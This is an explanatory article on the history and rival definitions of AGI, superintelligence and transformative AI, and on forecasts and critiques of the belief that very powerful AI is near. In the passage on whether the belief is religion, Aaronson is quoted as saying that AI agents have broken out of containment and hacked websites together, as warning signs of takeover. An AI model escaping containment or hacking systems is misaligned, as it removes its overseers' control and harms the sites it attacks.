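# The claim that very powerful AI is coming, and what "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean

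## Where do the terms come from, and what do they compare?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence, called superintelligence or ASI for short, means AI that far exceeds people across virtually all such tasks. Transformative AI means any AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however its abilities compare with a person's. Many AI researchers, company leaders and officials expect AI that fits at least one of these descriptions soon, and many of them add that the choice of word hardly matters.

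A company whose contract changes on the day somebody builds AGI needs an exact threshold for it, though a student deciding whether AI is worth studying doesn't. "AGI" and "superintelligence" date from different decades and were first used to make different comparisons.

### How the words arose

The field took the name "artificial intelligence" from a summer research project at Dartmouth College that the computer scientist John McCarthy began organizing in 1955. Its founders wanted machines that could reason and use language much as people do, but over the next decades the field mostly produced "narrow" AI, meaning systems that each perform a single kind of task, such as playing backgammon. Most of the later terms describe the gap between those systems and the original goal.

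The statistician Irving John Good described a machine that went well beyond that ambition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined it as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is severe because the machine has to beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and no human is the best at everything. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design even better ones. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early. The paper is usually dated 1965, the copyright year of its volume, though some databases give 1966. According to Good's own footnote, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper is based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963.

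The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a Foresight conference on nanotechnology and warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the job wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one in these jobs.

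The people who made the phrase popular had not heard of Gubrud. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for ideas and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Goertzel did not love it, but he thought the alternatives were worse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI" implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess champion. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

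The book came out in the mid-2000s, Goertzel began organizing conferences under the new name, and a few years later someone pointed out the 1997 paper. Histories that date the coinage to 2002, such as jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, are describing this revival. Goertzel admits the name has faults. He writes that no real intelligence is totally general, because every system is better at some kinds of problem than others. That leaves open how general a system must be to count as AGI, and people have given different answers ever since.

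The philosopher Nick Bostrom largely popularized the term "superintelligence". The first version of his paper on the subject, Bostrom (1997), gave the definition that others would repeat: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields included scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The revised version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because a single brain still beats them in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom left open what the intellect would be made of. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a mailing-list explainer from August of that year, even allowed for a human brain with extra circuitry.

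Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a much larger public. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than earlier work and called it a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and Good's older term interchangeably. In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by Mind Matters, called superintelligence "the hot new flavor", which arrived just as talk of AGI was becoming commonplace.

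In 2026 "superintelligence" acquired an official US meaning that has little to do with Bostrom's. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". He had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers what the existing statute calls AI, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Critics cited in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* object that researchers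 use the word for future systems more capable than people at everything. Readers of US government documents written since the order therefore have to check which meaning is intended.

### Five choices inside a definition

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other and with people. Jaggedness means that a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

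The unevenness, or "jaggedness", of AI abilities causes most of the trouble with definitions. As jasmi.news points out, AI systems were designing new proteins before they could reliably count the letters in "strawberry". Gubrud partly expected this in 1997, when he predicted that AI would be only roughly human in form and would bypass human equivalence instead of arriving at it. If machines improved evenly, everyone would see them match people at about the same time, but because they are jagged, observers can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is general.

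A system might prove theorems better than any living mathematician and handle most other written problems well, yet be unable to run a small shop for a month because it orders too much stock, forgets what it promised a supplier and gives discounts too readily. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that even a plain definition of AGI such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" involves several unstated choices, including which humans and which tasks. Whether this system counts as AGI depends on five such choices.

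The range of tasks comes first because "most" and "all" give different answers, and because "most" depends on how someone draws up the list. If a list has ninety written problems that last an hour and ten jobs that last a month, the theorem-prover could pass the ninety problems, and so most of the list. If the proportions were reversed, the same system would fail at most of it. There is no natural way to count intellectual tasks, so whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the result.

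Definitions also differ in which humans they use as the standard. Good and Bostrom compared their machines with the best people in every field, while definitions of AGI usually set a lower bar, such as a typical worker or a well-educated adult. Our system meets any individual standard for proving theorems, but whether it meets the standard for shopkeeping depends on the person chosen. An experienced shopkeeper would do far better, while a random adult with no retail training might also order too much stock and anger a supplier. A still higher standard compares the system with an organization. The system would then have to outdo the whole mathematical profession, whose members hold seminars, divide up the work and referee each other's papers, so outperforming each mathematician individually would not be enough to show that it meets this standard.

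Physical work is a simpler matter, at least on paper. Some definitions include it. One that researchers have used in expert surveys, cited by Aguilera Briones, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and that includes plumbing. Other definitions cover only intellectual work. The theorem-prover in the story above would still not qualify under those, because its mistakes in the shop are mistakes of judgment and memory. The shop would fail even if an assistant did all the lifting. Much of what people call physical or practical work has a large intellectual part, so a definition limited to "cognitive tasks" does not automatically exclude it.

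Definitions also differ on whether a system has to act or learn by itself. An early description by Goertzel, quoted by jasmi.news, called for autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. The researcher François Chollet goes further and treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, so performance on familiar tasks proves little. Researchers at Google DeepMind leave autonomy out of their requirements for AGI. Whether autonomy is required may decide how the theorem-prover is judged. Suppose the shop does well, but only with help from a person who checks in every hour, reminds the system of its promises and refuses the discounts. Someone who asks only for good answers to well-posed questions will be satisfied, while someone who asks for independence will say that the person is running the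 shop. If the system makes the same errors in its second month as in its first, that counts heavily against it under Chollet's approach, however good its proofs are.

The last choice is whether to measure ability or effect. A capability definition is based on what a system can do when someone tests it, and an effect definition on what happens in the world because of it. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" close to the border between the two, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. It concerns real jobs, but it still measures what machines could do. Transformative AI is defined by its effect. The funder Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky promoted the term, explicitly allowed that a system might qualify while lacking many human abilities. The theorem-prover could therefore be transformative without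 learning to keep a shop, if its mathematics led to new industries. Conversely, a system able to run every shop in a country has no effect on retail until shopkeepers adopt it, and diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, can take decades.

A capability definition counts the theorem-prover as general only if nearly all its choices are lenient, meaning that its list is mainly written problems, its threshold is "most", and it doesn't require independent action or learning. A single strict choice can rule the theorem-prover out. Aguilera Briones concludes that rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the dispute. This seems right for jagged systems. But a system that proved the theorems, ran the shop unaided, learned from its mistakes and fixed the plumbing would satisfy both the strict and the lenient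 capability definitions, and few people would still care which one was correct. The choice of definition matters most before then, while systems pass some of the tests and fail others.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Half of the imagined system now exists. The strongest AI models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked many of the proofs line by line. Working as agents, alone or in large teams, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Those companies also have stronger models that they have not released. More than a billion people use AI, and Americans can ask about public services on America.gov, a federal website that runs on models from Google and xAI. Models have the strongest record on work that a person or a program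 can check, such as proofs and software. It is harder to judge how well they handle open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or managing a business over months, partly because people disagree about what a good result is.

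## What does the belief that very powerful AI is coming consist of, and who holds it?

The belief that very powerful AI is coming combines four claims:

- AI will keep improving well past today's level.
- It will do most or all intellectual work.
- This will happen within years, or a couple of decades at most.
- The effect on society will rival or exceed that of the industrial revolution.

Someone can accept some of these without the others, though people often accept or reject them as a package. One person might expect AI to go on improving at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, without ever being able to run a shop competently. Another might expect AI to do all intellectual work, but not before 2080. The size of the effect is also a separate matter. In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, one of the researchers who call AI a "normal technology"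 described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. These researchers expect AI to spread gradually, and many people take them for skeptics.

### How its holders put it

Holden Karnofsky, who promoted the term "transformative AI", set out an early version of this belief in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could make this century the most important in human history. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

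Three years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much earlier date in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He took the trends in computing power and algorithms between the models GPT-2 and GPT-4, extended them by about four years, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant, roughly, a model that could do an AI researcher's job. Millions of copies would then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence could follow by the end of the decade. Many later versions of the belief depend on this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

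Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he also describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls its arrival a rite of passage for the human species. To convey the scale, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He writes that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He adds, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. The next month he put the chance of the "country of geniuses" arriving within ten years at 90%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's notes on an interview, *On Dwarkesh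 Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

Amodei's argument rests mostly on scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as developers train them with more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects powerful AI if these laws hold for only another year or two, and compares its likely effect on policy to the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics and of the industrial revolution on economic life. But the original scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text. They don't guarantee that better prediction will lead to better performance at essentially everything, though progress so far makes this more believable.

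Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture in Oxford in May 2026 that covered all four claims. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) argued that progress will continue because performance grows fairly predictably with computing power and data, and companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities. In his view, AI is already more capable than most individuals and is on its way to being more capable than all of humanity combined. He thought an AI able to build its own successor could arrive within two years.

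Clark also gave dates. He expects humans working with an AI system to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by April 2027, and companies that run themselves to have revenues of tens of millions of dollars by November 2027. He expects two-legged robots to do useful work beside tradespeople by April 2028, and AI systems to design their own successors without help by December 2028. He then challenged the audience to explain how the world could stay normal if all this happens. That is a good question for anyone who accepts his forecasts, but it does little to persuade someone who doubts these things will happen.

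The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came late to the belief that very powerful AI is coming soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term". AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this made little sense if the companies were about to produce a system that could learn on the job as people do. As late as early 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.

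By November Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics moved him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the fall of 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts much of this, but thinks it matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model. A system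 that tries thousands of ideas and keeps the ones that work could therefore be excellent at improving AI even if it is mediocre at founding new branches of mathematics.

### What believers and doubters expect of daily life

In *The Three AI Pills*, written in August 2026, Mowshowitz sorts people into four groups by how much AI they take seriously. In internet slang, being "pilled" on an idea means having come to believe in it.

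According to Mowshowitz, the largest group doesn't take even present AI seriously. These people have used a chatbot for trivial tasks, remember its old mistakes and expect their lives to go on as before. Others accept what AI can do now but assume it will stay at about that level. He thinks most economists and policy staff go no further than this. In his view, AI would matter about as much as the internet even if progress stopped today, so people who expect no further progress should still expect many tasks to change.

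People who take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence, expect AI to do most digital work, many current jobs to disappear and economic growth to speed up. Yet they think daily life will still look familiar, roughly as life in 1926 looks familiar from 2026. An office worker might lose a job and find a different one, then go home to a house and a dinner much like today's. They expect bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take, to slow everything down. They also tend to think that each increase in intelligence brings less benefit than the last.

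Those who expect superintelligence think AI would be better than humans at almost everything, so it would take the office worker's first job and then the one the worker moves to, unless the work specifically requires a human. They also expect AI to solve most remaining scientific problems quickly, until it reaches physical limits. Mowshowitz, who belongs to this group, considers the AGI-only view wrong but reasonable, and the two lower positions indefensible.

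Mowshowitz is less generous about the idea that intelligence has a low ceiling, which he calls "Intelligence Denialism". One reader replied that intelligence may be like the roundness of a ball, which can always increase but beyond some point makes no practical difference. Another suggested that AI could become superhuman at formal subjects such as mathematics and coding while improving only slowly wherever data is scarce. Someone who expects this unevenness to last for decades might believe that AI will surpass human mathematicians while people still run shops. That view doesn't fit comfortably in any of the four groups, because Mowshowitz places people on a single scale from less capable to more capable AI.

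### How widely people hold the four claims

Mowshowitz thinks that a large share of the staff at the leading AI companies expect superintelligence, and that most of the public has barely noticed what current systems can do. These are one well-informed writer's impressions. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reported a figure for one company in October 2026: 58% of Anthropic's staff expect its model Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027. Mowshowitz found the figure absurdly low, but it supports only the claim that AI will keep improving. A system could make such a discovery and still fail at most jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many employees expect AI to do all intellectual work.

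Researchers outside the companies have been more doubtful, at least about the method. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The blog post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* uses this figure as evidence against AGI arriving soon. But the question was about one way of building AGI, and a researcher could answer "very unlikely" while expecting a new method to succeed within five years. The same post cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that the age of scaling is over, but he had already co-founded a company to build superintelligence. The survey is also dated, since respondents answered before AI proved famous conjectures in 2026.

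A person's view of the dangers doesn't reliably indicate their view of the four claims. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* summarizes a *New York Times* report that professional forecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 1%. Someone could agree with those forecasters and still expect AI to do all intellectual work by 2035, because extinction would also require people to lose control of the AI.

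### Why many believers say that the label does not matter

Amodei writes about "powerful AI", Patel about "superintelligence" and Aschenbrenner about "AGI", and readers who follow all three rarely feel that they have changed the subject. The reasoning behind this relaxed attitude goes roughly as follows:

1. AI will be able to do most or all intellectual work within years, or a couple of decades at most.
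2. When it can, society will change at least as much as it did in the industrial revolution.
3. To prepare for such a change, people need to know roughly when it will come and how large it will be.
4. "AGI", "superintelligence", "transformative AI" and "powerful AI" are all names for the AI that will bring it.
5. So people can prepare equally well whichever name they use.

The statement about names rests on an unstated premise that the things these labels name will arrive close together and have similar effects. Mixing up the labels does little harm if that is true, but otherwise a reader can easily take the date from one meaning and the effect from another.

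Suppose that AI able to do most office tasks arrives in 2027, and AI that outperforms every expert at everything arrives in 2045. One forecaster calls the first system AGI and correctly predicts "AGI by 2027". Another calls the second system AGI and correctly predicts that AGI will cure most cancers. If a medical school believed both forecasters, assumed they meant the same system, and stopped training cancer doctors in 2027, its patients would have no new doctors for eighteen years.

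Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why this assumption used to look safe by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud. People could point at it from far away without caring about its exact shape, but today's uneven systems are already inside it. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

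Toner suggests that "superintelligence" can still serve the purpose that "AGI" once did, because it describes something much further from current systems. That may not last, since Clark, in the Oxford lecture, described systems available in May 2026 as superintelligences that "have shown up in the world".

The best defense of the hidden premise comes from Patel (2026), who accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is uneven. He describes even OpenAI's GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He still expects the gaps to close quickly. AI research is a narrow skill, but a better way of training models tends to improve them at many things at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to translate text and turned out to work for images as well. Patel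 thinks that if AI takes over this research, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Systems as general as people would follow within about a year, and would soon overtake people at everything. On this view, a forecaster's choice of definition hardly matters, because the dates would differ by only a year or two.

Cindy Wu objected on X that someone first has to define the measure the AI is supposed to improve, and that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures a system can't cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity.

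These tests would reveal a better learner, so Patel's answer is serious. But none of them resembles a month of running a shop or editing a video to a client's taste. The gaps close quickly only if better scores on short, checkable tests carry over to long jobs with vague goals. Past improvements have carried over to some extent, since GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. But it still can't replace the video editor, so there could be a long delay between the first system that someone calls AGI and the last.

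Even similar timing would not be enough, because the hidden premise also requires similar effects. In Mowshowitz's scheme, the AGI-only group expects a lot of disruption followed by fairly familiar lives, while those who expect superintelligence think people will become uncompetitive at nearly everything. The two groups would give a parent different advice about whether to save for a child's university fees.

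### Is the belief ideology or marketing?

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven made the best-known version of this charge in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025). Heaven sees the same magical thinking, search for hidden truths and longing for transcendence in the belief that people bring to religion. He also argues that the belief does practical harm because it draws huge sums of money and a lot of talent away from present problems, distorts people's picture of the real risks of technology, and serves the companies that promote it.

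Critics who compare the belief to a conspiracy theory need not claim that anyone is plotting. Their strongest point is that the belief can survive almost any outcome. If 2027 passes without AGI, a believer can move the date to 2030. If a system meets last year's definition and life goes on as before, the believer can say that real AGI is something more. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". A deadline for something so vague can look precise without committing anyone to much. This criticism applies even to careful believers, because a careful date is hard to use if the reader can't tell which event it is for.

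Other critics look at who benefits from the belief. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund based on his forecasts. A December 2025 essay in *Noema*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, treats the question of who gains from the belief as more fundamental than whether AGI is coming.

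The writer Jasmine Sun, at jasmi.news, traces the belief's vocabulary, timelines and risk scenarios to about fifty people in a subculture centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. Outsiders quoted in the *New York Times* report call the Berkeley part of that subculture an echo chamber, whose members live in shared houses, work in a shared office building and make the same grim predictions.

All this is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. A drug company profits when doctors believe its drug works, and the drug may still work. Profit also explains some people's belief much better than others'. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit with eight employees that looks for mathematical ways to predict what AI systems will do. He sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will build AI much better than humans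 at almost everything, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He advises pausing work on the most advanced algorithms, which would cost the AI companies a lot of money.

Christiano belongs to the community that critics call an echo chamber, so his example is better evidence against the charge of marketing than against the charge of groupthink. Mike Winer, a mathematician at the same nonprofit, responds to the charge of groupthink by saying that the people who understand the technology best are also the most frightened by it. This could be a selection effect, since frightened people are the most likely to give up a career in physics, as Winer did, and move to Berkeley to work on AI safety. It is harder to dismiss a comment from one of Winer's visitors, Reese Pathak, a statistician at the nearby university, who said that AI now solves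 in hours problems he had expected to work on for years.

Believers also dispute the comparison with religion. Amodei criticizes people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and recalls that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that twenty years ago he and other skeptics said there would be warning signs before any AI takeover, such as AI agents that break out of containment and hack websites together, or AI that solves Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson accuses today's skeptics of repeatedly changing their test by accepting each new achievement as obvious and then waiting for the next one.

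This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that no evidence could count for or against the belief. It also shows that skeptics can change their criteria after the fact as easily as believers can. But it mainly supports the claim that AI will keep improving. An AI solving a Millennium Prize problem is weaker evidence about how soon AI will do all intellectual work, and weaker still about whether the effect will match the industrial revolution.

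Toner largely agrees with the complaint about vague deadlines, and says that people who expect radical change should name the specific milestone they think will bring it, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Clark's dated predictions come close to this, because by the end of November 2027 anyone will be able to check whether there are self-running companies with revenues of tens of millions of dollars, without first agreeing on what AGI means.

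## What counts as AGI?

Several groups of researchers have tried to define "AGI" so that it is as easy to check as Clark's forecasts. Most of their definitions measure a system in one of five ways: by the paid work it can do, its rank among skilled adults, its scores on mental tests designed for people, how efficiently it learns, or whether it beats experts who have a fixed time for the task. The theorem-prover from earlier is a hard case for all of them because it outdoes every living mathematician but can't run a shop for a month.

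### Paid work

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires listing the work that people pay for, comparing the system with the people who do that work, and checking that the system needs little supervision. The system has to outperform people at more than half of the work, but the charter doesn't specify whether to measure that share by jobs, hours or wages. A system that outperformed lawyers, programmers and accountants, but not cleaners, carers or builders, would score much higher by wages than by hours.

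In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues like that this definition offers a yardstick and ignores how a system works inside. But they object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. The wording also suggests that a system must be in use before it counts, since work creates value only when somebody does it. A law that kept AI out of hospitals could then delay AGI even if the AI systems themselves stayed the same.

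A bigger problem is that what counts as economically valuable work changes as machines improve. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, people stop paying much for translation, and it shrinks as a share of economically valuable work. The work that keeps its price is mostly work that machines still do badly. A system could therefore take over 60% of the work of 2018 and still fail the definition in 2035, because by then people mostly pay for other things. Measuring against the work of a particular year would solve this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

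The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed replacing the list with a single task, turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months. This is much easier to check, and the theorem-prover would probably fail for the same reasons it fails in the shop. But a lucky speculator could pass, and Morris and colleagues worry about the behavior a test of pure profit might encourage.

OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the term "AGI". In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles that are less about a future AGI and more about the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

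### Rank among skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with a ladder:

- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Exceptional:** at least as good as the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than every human

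The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are judged only against those of adults who are fluent in English. A narrow system reaches a level on one task or a small set of tasks, while a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A general system doesn't need to have a body, be conscious or have customers.

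In September 2023 the group rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", because they were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other things. "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, while OpenAI's economic threshold fits "Exceptional" better. The levels are useful in an argument because two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI may find that they agree on its level and differ only about which level counts as AGI.

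The ladder's main weakness is the word "most". Morris and colleagues decline to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also write that a system isn't an AGI at a given level if someone finds tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Someone can nearly always find such tasks for a jagged system. The theorem-prover might therefore be a Competent AGI if 60% of tasks is enough, but not if the threshold is 95% or if a single counterexample disqualifies it.

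The ladder also has five grades of performance but only two of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality too. Its five levels depend on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). That would give the theorem-prover partial credit for breadth, but somebody would still have to write the list of tasks.

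Nobody had such a list in 2023, and the 2023 paper doesn't offer a benchmark. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out the mental abilities that an AGI should match, and finds that existing tests neither cover all of human cognition nor compare systems with people reliably enough. In the announcement *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to compete to build the missing tests. So for more than two years after the 2023 paper was published, there was no agreed way to decide which of its levels a system had reached.

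A second 2026 paper from Google DeepMind deals with unevenness directly. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by measuring how far a model is from people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They cap z at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z values. In their two-task example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives a mean of 0.49 and J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 above average, so on these tasks it was both better (mean 1.38) and more even (J = 0.91). A low J doesn't mean that a system is capable, because one that is equally bad at everything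 has J = 0.

In this paper Morris and colleagues define AGI by the floor of a system's general abilities, however far its best abilities rise above it. The theorem-prover's floor is somewhere near its skill at shopkeeping, and getting better at proofs would not raise it. This standard is stricter than doing well on most tasks, and it makes AGI a poor warning of social change. As Morris and colleagues point out, very uneven systems with the right strengths could transform society long before their floor reaches the human level.

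### Mental tests designed for people

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by a group of 33 researchers (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

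| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

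The tests behind these scores are mostly easy for people. They include recalling the gist of a story some time after hearing it, keeping a musical beat, and noticing when a video shows something impossible. Models lose points on memory retrieval when they make things up. They scored zero on memory storage because developers freeze a model after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its conversations.

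As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from the summer of 2025, before AI proved famous conjectures in 2026, so its 57% isn't a score for current systems. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps and thought only long-term memory needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

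The main weakness is that these tests were calibrated on people. Someone who is good at one kind of mental test is usually good at others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the debate about AGI has largely ignored research on *g*. This correlation is why a short test can predict so much about a person, but it may not hold for a machine. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be a sign of a neurological problem in a person. So a machine could pass every test on the list and still lack some ability that nobody thought to test because people who have the others usually have it too.

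Hendrycks and colleagues test separate abilities anyway because a system can sometimes complete a whole task by compensating for an ability it lacks. A model with no lasting memory can reread an entire conversation before each reply and appear to remember it. Khoja and Hiscott call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it stops being practical over weeks or months, which is about how long the shop runs before it gets into trouble.

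Parts of the standard are also odd. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and the speed tests include moving a mouse pointer. Many people widely considered generally intelligent would score well below 100%. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a prediction of what AI will do to jobs, and they describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI".

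### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet equates intelligence with efficient learning and rejects defining it by adding up skills. His 2019 definition, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how much the new tasks differ from what it practiced.

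On Chollet's view, intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. If two people learn a card game that neither has seen before, and one plays well after five hands while the other needs five thousand, the first is more intelligent, even though they end up equally good. The comparison would be worthless if the first had played a nearly identical game since childhood. Similarly, a high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of an AI's intelligence, because a developer with enough data can train a system to score well on almost any such task.

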